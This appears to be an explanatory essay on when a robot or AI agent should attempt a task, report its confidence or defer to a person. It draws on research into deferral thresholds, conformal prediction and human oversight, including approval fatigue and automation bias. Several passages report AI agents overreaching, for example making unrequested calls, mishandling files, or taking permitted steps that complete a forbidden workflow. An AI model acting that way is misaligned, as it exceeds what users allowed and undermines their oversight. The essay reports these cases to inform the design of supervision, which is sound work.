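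Subtler movements are easier to misread. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that a nonverbal warning before poor performance can give people more appropriate expectations, but adds that researchers seldom distinguish between the states a robot's movements might express. If the home robot pauses in front of the stove, the owner may not know whether it is uncertain about its grip, looking for the handle, or waiting for her to move.

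These studies used different tasks and measured different things, so they don't establish which form is best. For a first attempt, a specific reason for doubt seems the most useful, because the owner can check it, for example by weighing the pan, and change the task. She can't check whether a figure like 60% is right. A number is more useful when she has many similar tasks to assign and a record of past forecasts.

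### When would silence be safer?

Whether a report is better than none depends on how often it is right and how serious a mistake is. Suppose a supervisor has 100 tasks, scored as in the grid experiment. The robot succeeds at 90% of the 50 easy tasks and 20% of the 50 hard ones. She can't tell them apart, so without a report she does best by letting the robot do them all. If she gets a report on each task, she follows it. When it is unfavourable, she does the task by hand and finishes with 2 points for that task.

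| Report | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.75 |
| Always "good" | 2.75 |
| Correctly identifies every task as easy or hard | 3.25 |
| Correct for 71% of easy tasks and 71% of hard ones | 2.75 |
| Random choice of "good" or "bad" | 2.38 |

A report that is always favourable doesn't help the person, because it never changes her decision. She is worse off with a report that is right less than 71% of the time than with no report.

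The report must be more accurate when failures are more serious. Suppose a failure loses her 20 points instead of leaving her with none. Without a report, she should now do every task by hand and earn an average of 2 points. Even a perfect report would raise her average only to 2.25, because she would hand over only the easy tasks, and the robot still fails at some of those. The report would have to be correct about 97% of the time to be better than no report. Most of the danger comes from hard tasks that the robot reports as easy.

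This assumes that a supervisor without a report chooses the safer option. The owner may not, since she may take her robot's silence to mean that carrying soup is no different from carrying plates. If she would otherwise let it try, even an unreliable warning could prevent a burn, while a false alarm would only leave her carrying the pan herself. A false reassurance does harm mainly if she would otherwise have refused. A robot that has never carried liquid, and has no tested way to estimate its chances of success, should therefore tell her so instead of giving her a percentage.

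## When should a robot stop and ask?

A confidence report helps only if the owner reads it before every task. She may prefer a robot that starts familiar jobs by itself and stops to ask her about the others. Engineers call it deferral when a machine passes a decision or a task to a person. A robot that defers needs a rule for when to ask.

### The attempt-or-ask threshold

Suppose a safe delivery of the soup is worth 10 points to the owner and a spill costs her 90. If the robot asks, she carries the pan herself. That is worth 8 points, because the soup arrives but she has to interrupt what she was doing. If the robot's chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

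10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

This is more than 8 only if p is above 98%. In general, if success gains G, failure loses L and asking is worth A, the robot should attempt the task only if

p > (A + L)/(G + L)

A robot that estimates a 99% chance of success will go ahead, expecting 9 points. If the true chance is 90%, the attempt is worth 0 points on average, and asking would have been worth 8.

Now suppose the pan holds cold water and a spill loses only 1 point. The threshold falls to 9/11, or about 82%. The robot again estimates its chance of success at 99% when it is really 90%, but both figures are above the threshold. The attempt is worth 8.9 points, so going ahead is still the right choice.

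The robot therefore doesn't need an exact probability, only one on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about programs that sort inputs into two classes. If the threshold is 80%, the robot makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%. But when a failure would be very harmful, the threshold is close to 100%, and a small overestimate can lead to the wrong decision.

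The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a recognition program should refuse to classify an input. In the usual version, a correct answer carries no penalty, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c. An answer with probability p of being right carries a penalty of 1 − p on average, so the program should answer only if p is above 1 − c.

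The soup example fits this formula. Compared with a safe delivery, asking loses 2 points and a spill loses 100. The loss from asking is 2% of the loss from a spill, so the threshold is 98%. With cold water, asking loses 2 points and a spill loses 11, which again gives a threshold of 82%.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Chow's rule requires a true probability, but a language model's stated confidence is usually too high. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by setting the threshold from past cases. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model chooses a robot's next action, and the robot asks a person when the choice is unclear.

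For example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The model proposes four actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

KnowNo turns these confidences into a decision by conformal prediction, the method that FAIL-Detect used to set its alarms:

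1. The researchers collect past cases and mark the correct action in each. The score of a case is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so a high score means that the model gave the correct action little confidence.
2. They choose an error target, ε, and sort the N scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off.
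4. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 past cases and an error target of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85. The robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 15%. If the model gives 70% to the plastic bowl and 20% to the metal one, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If it gives them 92% and 5%, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

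If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank all the scores from lowest to highest. The score is no higher than the cut-off if it takes one of the first 90 places. So the correct action stays on the robot's list with a probability of 90%, or slightly more if some scores are equal. This is true even if the model's confidences are badly calibrated.

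For a task with several decisions, Ren and colleagues score the whole sequence by the lowest confidence the model gives the correct action at any step. The error target then applies to the whole plan, so they don't have to multiply the chances for each step.

### What the guarantee covers

If the correct action is on the list, the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person, who picks it. The robot therefore ends up with the correct action in at least 90% of new cases. This figure is an average over all kinds of cases, so the robot may do much worse on some kinds. Suppose 90% of requests involve dishes and 10% involve liquids. The robot could get the correct action 98% of the time with dishes and only 18% of the time with liquids, and still reach 90% overall.

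The 90% success rate also includes the cases in which a person helped. Suppose the robot asks for help in 80 cases out of 100 and acts alone in 20. All ten errors could be among those 20, so half of its independent decisions could be wrong.

A set of 99 past cases may also be unrepresentative by chance. The 90% is an average over all the sets the researchers could have collected, and about one set in a hundred would give a true rate below 82%. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by using 400 past cases and a stricter cut-off, so that the promised rate holds with 99% probability. Marking the correct actions in 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

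The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. It therefore does not cover the owner's main worry about the soup, which is whether the robot can do what she asks. KnowNo only checks whether the robot knows what she wants. Her request has only one sensible meaning, so the model would probably give nearly all its confidence to "carry the pan to the table". That would leave only one action, and the robot would lift the pan without asking.

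Ren and colleagues tested this on real robots. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which the robot didn't know. In another, a wheeled robot handled objects and rubbish in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds actions to the list, starting with the most likely, until their total confidence reaches a set level. They chose that level so both methods would produce correct plans equally often.

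| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target for correct plans in both experiments and asked for help less often than the simpler method. But in the kitchen it completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It also asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials.

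A robot with a weaker language model asks for help more often, but does not necessarily make more errors. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. When it replaced the kitchen robot's original model, the system still met its target for correct plans by asking for help in 86% of cases.

### When new cases differ from past ones

The ranking argument fails when a new case comes from a different source. If all the past cases involve cups and plates, the correct action in a task with a blowtorch may score higher than any of them. The robot would then drop that action from its list. If a single wrong action remained, it would carry that action out without asking.

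One remedy is to leave a margin for change. Suppose engineers are sure that the move from a test kitchen to a real one changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. They can then aim for 95% in the test kitchen, using the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, and still guarantee 90% in the real one. Statisticians call such methods robust conformal prediction. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies them to safe planning, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies a related method to interactive settings. These methods need a limit on how much conditions can change, and nobody has the data to set one for a first attempt with a liquid.

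Other researchers test what happens after a change without claiming a guarantee. *INSIGHT* (2025) compares conformal triggers with a learned model that predicts when a robot needs help, and includes tests with unfamiliar objects and new object positions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) retrained a language model to ask less often. They report that it remained robust on a real robot when the tasks and surroundings differed from those used to train it and set its cut-off. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would remain robust after a different change.

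In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm uses stored demonstrations as examples. A small network estimates how far the arm's next movement will differ from an expert's, and the robot asks the expert to take over when this estimate exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold from the results of whole tasks, so it also accounts for failures to carry out a correct plan.

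To choose the limit, the researchers run the robot on a set of tasks with each of many candidate limits and count the failures. They accept a candidate only if a robot that failed as often as the user is willing to tolerate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Among the accepted candidates, they choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help. In tests with three robot models on four sets of tasks, the system raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points over the same approach without requests for help. It met the user's target in most settings.

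This takes many trial runs. If there are 20 candidates and the researchers want at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any of them, each candidate must pass a test at the 0.25% level. If the user tolerates a 10% failure rate, even a candidate with no failures needs 57 runs, because 0.9^57 is just below 0.0025. For carrying soup, where the user tolerates only 2%, it needs 297 runs. The test runs must also come from the same mix of tasks as the robot will meet later, so carrying soup would no longer be a new task by the time the home robot had a suitable limit for it.

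Liu and colleagues also store the expert's corrections as further demonstrations, so the robot can use them the next time it meets a similar situation.

### Learning how much autonomy to take

So far the robot has had two choices, to act alone or to ask. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give it four levels of autonomy:

- a person does the task
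- the robot asks for approval before each action
- the robot acts while a person watches and can take over
- the robot acts without supervision

The robot chooses a level for each action in each situation by comparing expected penalties, which include a penalty for using the person's time. Suppose the penalty is 2 points if the owner considers a request for approval, 1 point if she stands by and watches, and another 10 points if she has to take over. Watching then has a lower expected penalty than approval if she has to take over less than 10% of the time. The robot doesn't know this percentage at first, so it estimates it from how often she approves, refuses or takes over.

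The robot may use only the levels that a person has allowed for that situation, and it must get permission before trying a new one. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration". They recommend strict initial limits where a failure would be serious, for example when a self-driving car is near pedestrians or visibility is poor.

In a test of the system, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus, using crossings with different amounts of traffic and doors whose colours had different meanings in different buildings. During the first delivery, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 150th delivery on the same route, it did 87.5% of its actions without supervision and left the rest to a person. By then it had needed about 275 responses, most of them early on. With random destinations, it chose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere on the campus after about 450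 deliveries and 375 responses.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy given how the person will respond, so it depends on both the person and the robot. They acknowledge that a person who misunderstands the robot's abilities can make the system less competent in this sense. If the owner wrongly refuses every time the robot asks to carry plates, it will learn to leave them to her.

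A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from correct responses. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and it can't tell the two types apart. A person who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to the robot to be answering at random. The robot will then learn to act with little autonomy on any door, which is inefficient but fairly safe. The soup example is more dangerous, because a robot that doesn't record whether an object contains liquid may apply the permission it was given for plates to the full pan.

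In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) add a method for the robot to gradually make finer distinctions between situations, so that it can account for the person's responses. They also see it as an advantage that the robot can obey a limit without knowing the reason for it. For example, a person can forbid it to use an icy pavement alone even if its sensors can't detect black ice.

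The method gives the robot no feedback when it acts without supervision. If the owner lays a slippery new floor after the robot has reached that level, nobody will be watching to take over, and the robot won't learn from her responses that it should return to a lower level.

### The robot that is wrongly sure

A robot that asks only when its own confidence estimate is low will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

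Suppose the home robot faces 100 new tasks with the same values as the soup. It estimates a 70% chance of success for 30 of them and 99% for the other 70, so it asks about the 30 and attempts the 70. If the true success rate for those 70 is 90%, each attempt is worth 8 points less than asking, and the robot ends up 560 points worse off than if it had asked about them all. Raising the threshold from 98% to 98.5% would not change any of its decisions.

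The rule also makes the robot ask an unnecessary question when it underestimates its chance of success, but go ahead without asking when it overestimates that chance. The tasks it attempts without asking are therefore the ones for which its estimate is most likely to be too high. Language-model agents are prone to this because many of them overestimate their chance of success.

Long before there were language models, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes, which for a home robot could mean a higher threshold for liquids than for dishes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, recommend choosing the threshold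 from measured rates of right and wrong answers when the probabilities are only estimates. Like KnowNo, both solutions need results from similar tasks.

Designers can also separate the decision to refuse from the program that makes the prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues describe using a detector of unfamiliar inputs as a filter. The filter doesn't use the prediction program's confidence, so it can't be misled when that confidence is false, but it also can't learn which familiar-looking inputs the program tends to get wrong.

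### Triggers that don't depend on the robot's estimate

The owner can also tell the robot to ask whenever a condition holds that it can check without estimating its chance of success. The simplest condition is that the robot is attempting a kind of task for the first time. The robot searches its log for earlier tasks of that kind and asks if it finds none, even if it estimates a 99.9% chance of success.

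The reference class problem applies here too. If the log lists only "carry an object to the table", carrying the soup will count as familiar, so the entries should also record whether a container is open, how heavy it is and whether its contents are hot.

The owner also has to decide when the robot may stop asking. By the calculation behind the rule of three, she would need 149 safe carries in a row to show with 95% confidence that the robot's success rate is above the 98% threshold for hot soup. For cold water, where the threshold is 82%, she would need 15.

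A robot could also ask when it leaves the conditions it was tested in. If the manufacturer tested the arm with loads of up to two kilograms, the robot should ask before it carries a three-kilogram pan. Basich and colleagues give the example of a car that may at first drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in clear weather.

This works only for conditions that the robot can measure and its designers thought to list. It can also miss a dangerous combination. A heavy pot and a polished floor may each be within the tested range even if nobody has tested them together.

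A robot should ask before some actions because nobody can undo them. In the 2020 study by Basich and colleagues, a self-driving car has to cross into the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle. It must get permission before it enters the lane, because once there it can't safely stop and wait for an answer. It then has to rely on a person to take over if necessary. For the same reason, the home robot should ask before it lifts the pan, not halfway across the kitchen. A software agent can draft an email without permission but should ask before sending it.

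This trigger fits the threshold rule well, because mistakes that people can undo usually do less harm, so the robot needs less certainty before acting. But someone has to foresee the consequences of each action. For example, a deleted file can be recovered only if the backup works, and spilled cold water can damage a laptop on the floor.

If the robot can make a small trial that does little harm, it may not need to ask about the real task until it has some results. It could carry the pan with cold water in it, first for one metre and then all the way to the table. How much the owner learns depends on what she already believes. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot can keep a liquid level and will succeed 99.5% of the time, or that it can't and will succeed 30% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, three successful trials raise her forecast for the next attempt to 97.6%, and a fourth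 raises it to 98.9%, which is above the threshold for soup.

Four trials are enough here, instead of 149, because the owner has ruled out every success rate between the two possibilities. If the robot might also succeed 90% of the time, four successes would hardly distinguish that rate from the best case. Testing with cold water also works only if the soup moves like water, which a thick stew does not, and if someone checks for spills.

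The trial gives the owner the most information for a physical task, and asking before irreversible actions limits the harm when every forecast is wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a simple way to combine several refusal rules, which is to refuse if any applies. A home robot could use all these triggers together with its own estimate. But there is still little evidence that they prevent accidents. Basich and colleagues built some of the triggers into their simulations, but they measured costs and the choice of autonomy level, not how many accidents the triggers prevented.

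### The cost of asking too often

Each additional trigger also makes the robot ask more often. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 tasks with the same values as the soup. It succeeds 99.5% of the time at 950 of them and 50% of the time at the other 50. On average, an attempt gains 9.5 points on an easy task and loses 40 on a hard one.

| When the robot asks | Questions | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 7,025 |
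| Always | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| For 40 of the hard tasks and 100 of the easy ones | 140 | 8,795 |
| For the 50 hard tasks only | 50 | 9,425 |

The imperfect trigger does better than always asking, even though it misses ten hard tasks and most of its questions are unnecessary. The comparison depends on the value of the owner's time. If she is busy and each question subtracts 4 points instead of 2, always asking earns 6,000 points, less than never asking, while the imperfect trigger still earns 8,515.

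This assumes she considers each question carefully. After a hundred needless questions, she may start to approve every request without looking. Asking then loses her 2 points and changes nothing, so a task with a 90% chance of success is worth −2 points instead of 0. Even a careful answer helps only if she judges the risk well.

Developers can make a robot ask fewer questions by training it to choose better. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang and colleagues penalized the language model during training when a wrong action passed the cut-off along with the correct one. The retrained model asked for help less often than models trained by ordinary methods or by an earlier method that also used conformal prediction. The guarantee stays the same for familiar kinds of cases because the researchers calculate a new cut-off for the retrained model.

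The owner can also approve a group of tasks at once. For example, she might let the robot carry any closed container under two kilograms across a dry floor. That would save her many questions about jars and lunch boxes, but the robot would still have to ask about the soup.

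## When is a person the better judge of the risk?

When the robot stops to ask, it hands the risk judgement to its owner. That helps only if she judges the risk better than the robot would have. She may be in a good position to judge how much harm a failure would do, but not how likely one is.

### Chance, harm and acceptability

The owner and the robot each have evidence about the chance of failure that the other lacks. The robot can measure how hard its fingers press and how much current its arm motors draw under a heavy pan, and it has a log of every plate it has carried. The owner sees none of this, and she tends to judge a machine as if it were a person with the same record. But she may know facts that are missing from the robot's model, for example that the pan's handle is loose or that her son waxed the hall floor this morning.

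The same is true of software agents. An agent can look up how often a server has failed to restart, but the agent's supervisor may know that the accountants are closing the year's books today and that nobody should touch the server before six.

A person usually judges harm better than a robot, because the robot can consider only the harms that its designers listed. It may correctly predict that half a litre of soup would land on the floor, but the owner knows who plays there and what a burn would mean for a child. This advantage shrinks when the harm is technical, since someone who doesn't program may know less than a software agent about what a database command would delete.

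Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who is entitled to accept it. The owner may accept a stain on her own carpet or a burn on her own foot, but she has less freedom to accept a risk for a guest who doesn't know that the robot has never carried soup. Greater accuracy would not entitle the robot to make these decisions. It also could not answer for the result, as she can by paying for the guest's ruined coat or explaining herself to the child's father.

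Having the standing to judge a risk doesn't make a person's judgements consistent, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Beforehand, they said which kinds of action they wanted it to take automatically, ask about, or never take. Even among participants who approved or refused every action themselves, the results matched these preferences only about 75% of the time.

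Yan also distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person would accept it. Nobody had asked the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let it do so. Yan counts the call as overreach because it went beyond the task. But the people who allowed it may have found it helpful, and their view matters a lot in deciding what is acceptable.

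### Does adding a person improve the decision?

Whether a person improves a machine's decision depends largely on which of the two is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

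When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the owner does when her robot reports its confidence and asks her.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows both patterns. People used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds, and the AI was equally accurate at both tasks. The last three rows of the table are calculations that assume people's errors are independent of the AI's.

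| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases in which at least one of the two would be right | 88% | 95% |
| When only one was right, how often the final answer was right | 60% | 86% |
| The same, if people had always followed the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

People were good at telling when to overrule the AI on the birds, but on the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

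The owner has spent years carrying pans around small children, so by this reasoning she should be a good judge of a wet floor or a toddler's habits. But she has no experience with robots that carry liquids, and on a first attempt no record shows whether her forecasts or the robot's are more accurate.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people would work with current AI agents. Researchers could also score the outcomes, but judgments about whether a risk is acceptable often have no outcome to score. Still, the owner's choice resembles the experiments' decision tasks, in which people picked from a fixed set of options. In those tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

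People may do better if they can learn from results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two alone with this feedback (g = 0.12) and did slightly worse without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

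The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with g = 0.30 in studies that gave feedback and −0.31 in studies that did not. None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about them may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. In any case, the owner has no such feedback before a first attempt.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer that each side do only the part of a task at which it is clearly better, which is an argument for dividing the risk judgement between the owner and the robot. There is little direct evidence for this, because only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant.

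### Too little time

The owner might let the robot start and keep an eye on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of supervision often fails in a paper about automated factories and aircraft, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. According to Bainbridge, this arrangement damages the abilities it depends on:

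- Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour without losing concentration.
- Manual skills fade without practice, but an operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong.
- Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such picture.
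- A computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow. The operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, although the designers may have brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Experiments with automated cars have since measured how quickly people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment, and when the warning made a sound or vibrated. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at something else.

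Average response times varied widely, from 0.87 seconds in a study where people only had to brake at a bright red stop sign to 19.8 seconds in one where drivers had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that gives average response times for the most common time limits.

| Time available | Average time to take over |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
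| 7 s | 3.04 s |

A driver can grab the wheel before she has understood the danger, so these averages are less reassuring than they look. Another review found that people with more time took over more slowly but more competently, and that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds. A third considered 10 seconds adequate.

Attention alone doesn't make a person a good judge of the risk either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) covers three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable but imperfect automation. Its subtitle describes the problem as "incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel". In related work, 76 drivers supervised an automated car for half an hour before the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed an obstacle. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed.

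If the pan of soup slips from a gripper 90 centimetres above the floor, it lands in 0.43 seconds, half the time those drivers needed to brake at a stop sign. The owner's judgement can prevent that accident only if she makes it before the robot lifts the pan.

### Too many requests

People who supervise software agents often have time to consider each decision, but an agent may ask for hundreds of decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

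The company therefore had a research firm test 1,053 paid software testers. At one point in each session, the firm replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

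Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with an automatic check. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own work. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what researchers call approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who approve an agent's actions are usually trying to get their own work done at the same time.

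Yan's participants did better. The group that decided on each of the 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They had far fewer requests to judge, and each one described the action in plain language. The studies differ in too many other ways for us to know how much either feature helped.

Reducing the number of requests didn't help by itself. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They approved most of the rest when the agent asked. The study doesn't establish why they approved so much, and Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

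A person also can't judge risks that an agent's request for permission leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that mishandled files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, permission to run a file called "setup.py" sounds routine, but it covers whatever code the file contains.

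Sometimes the missing information is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an agent's request to share a folder with a client is harmless unless the agent moved salary records into that folder earlier.

### Confident but wrong

Even people who examine a machine's work can miss its errors. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated answer instead of looking for one's own evidence. The volunteers who followed a faulty robot through a smoke-filled building may have shown an extreme form of this bias.

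In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary case by asking 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a hidden fault that passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

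Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. They fixed the hidden faults in 28% of cases in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time spent and programming skill were better signs of a good review than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

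A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, a supervisor who has just seen an agent fail will judge the next task better than the one after it.

Supervision has helped in other settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, mainly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. Supervising took more mental effort, and they noticed less of the page outside the agent's path.

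People also seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, but only 3% of the agent's individual requests. Some probably reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they have spotted a danger. But a plan shows the purpose of the whole job, which a single command rarely does.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that programmers do much of their supervision before an agent starts, by setting limits for it and revising its plan with it. More experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more often (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026), so they don't necessarily pay less attention.

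### Dividing the judgement about the soup

Suppose the owner can see her toddler playing in the next room. The robot can't see him, but it can measure its grip. Neither of them knows how the soup will move when the robot turns or stops.

The robot should report what it can measure. The pan weighs three kilograms, its gripper has held five, and its log contains no liquids.

The owner should judge the harm. In the earlier example, a safe delivery was worth 10 points, carrying the pan herself was worth 8 and a spill cost 90, so the robot needed a 98% chance of success. If the toddler might run in, she may put the cost of a spill at 990. The threshold then rises to

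(8 + 990)/(10 + 990) = 99.8%

A robot that correctly estimated its chance of success at 99% but used the old penalty of 90 would go ahead. That would be the wrong decision, because with the child nearby the attempt is worth 0 points on average.

Showing that the robot meets the new threshold would take about 1,500 safe trips in a row, which is impractical. But the owner can bring the threshold back to 98% by shutting the door to the next room, without knowing anything about robots.

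They still need to find out how the soup moves. When the robot brakes steadily, the soup's surface tilts at a slope equal to the braking rate divided by gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. In a pan 24 centimetres across and filled to 2 centimetres below the rim, the soup reaches the rim when the slope is 2/12. This happens when the robot brakes at about 1.6 metres per second squared, enough to stop from 0.8 metres per second in half a second. A sudden stop makes the soup slosh higher, and a tilted gripper leaves less room, so the formula gives only a rough limit and they need a trial.

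The owner can fill the pan with cold water to the same level and have the robot carry it along the same route. A spill would be enough reason to doubt, for now, that the robot meets the 98% standard, because a robot that met it would spill on its first trip at most 2% of the time. A dry floor would be much weaker evidence that the robot does meet it. She can learn more from a trip without a spill by checking how high the water rose inside the pan. If it stayed well below the rim on every turn and stop, she has measured a safety margin.

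The trial can't show whether steam will cloud the robot's camera, whether the hot handle will affect its grip, or whether the toddler will open the door. After seeing the result, the owner still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Conditions for each judge

The robot and the person should both judge the risk with the soup, because neither has everything needed to judge it alone. In other cases, one of them should clearly have the main say, or neither has enough evidence to judge.

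| Condition | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger depends on something the machine can't sense | Let the person judge | A child is in the next room |
| The harm falls on people whose consent matters | Ask them, or someone entitled to decide for them | A guest is sitting beside the robot's path |
| The person has seen the results of many similar decisions | Let the person judge | A cook decides whether a pan is too full |
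| The chance of failure depends on measurements inside the machine | Let the machine estimate it | A motor is close to its load limit |
| There are many similar tasks, and the machine's past forecasts match the results | Let the machine judge, and check samples | The robot carries plates every day |
| Someone must respond within a few seconds | Let the machine respond, within limits that a person set beforehand | The robot stops when someone steps in front of it |
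| Neither has relevant results, but a trial would do little harm | Test | The pan holds cold water |
| Neither has relevant results, but a safer version of the task exists | Restrict | The pan is half full and the door is shut |
| Neither has relevant results, and a failure would be severe and irreversible | Refuse | The only possible trial is the real task, with a child in the way |

In some situations, one condition favors a person's judgment and another favors the machine's. For example, a self-driving car may have to respond in half a second to a danger that raises moral questions. The car then has to act, but people can decide beforehand what speed or distance is acceptable.

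Bainbridge argues that if a failure would develop within seconds, an industrial plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should refuse to build the plant.

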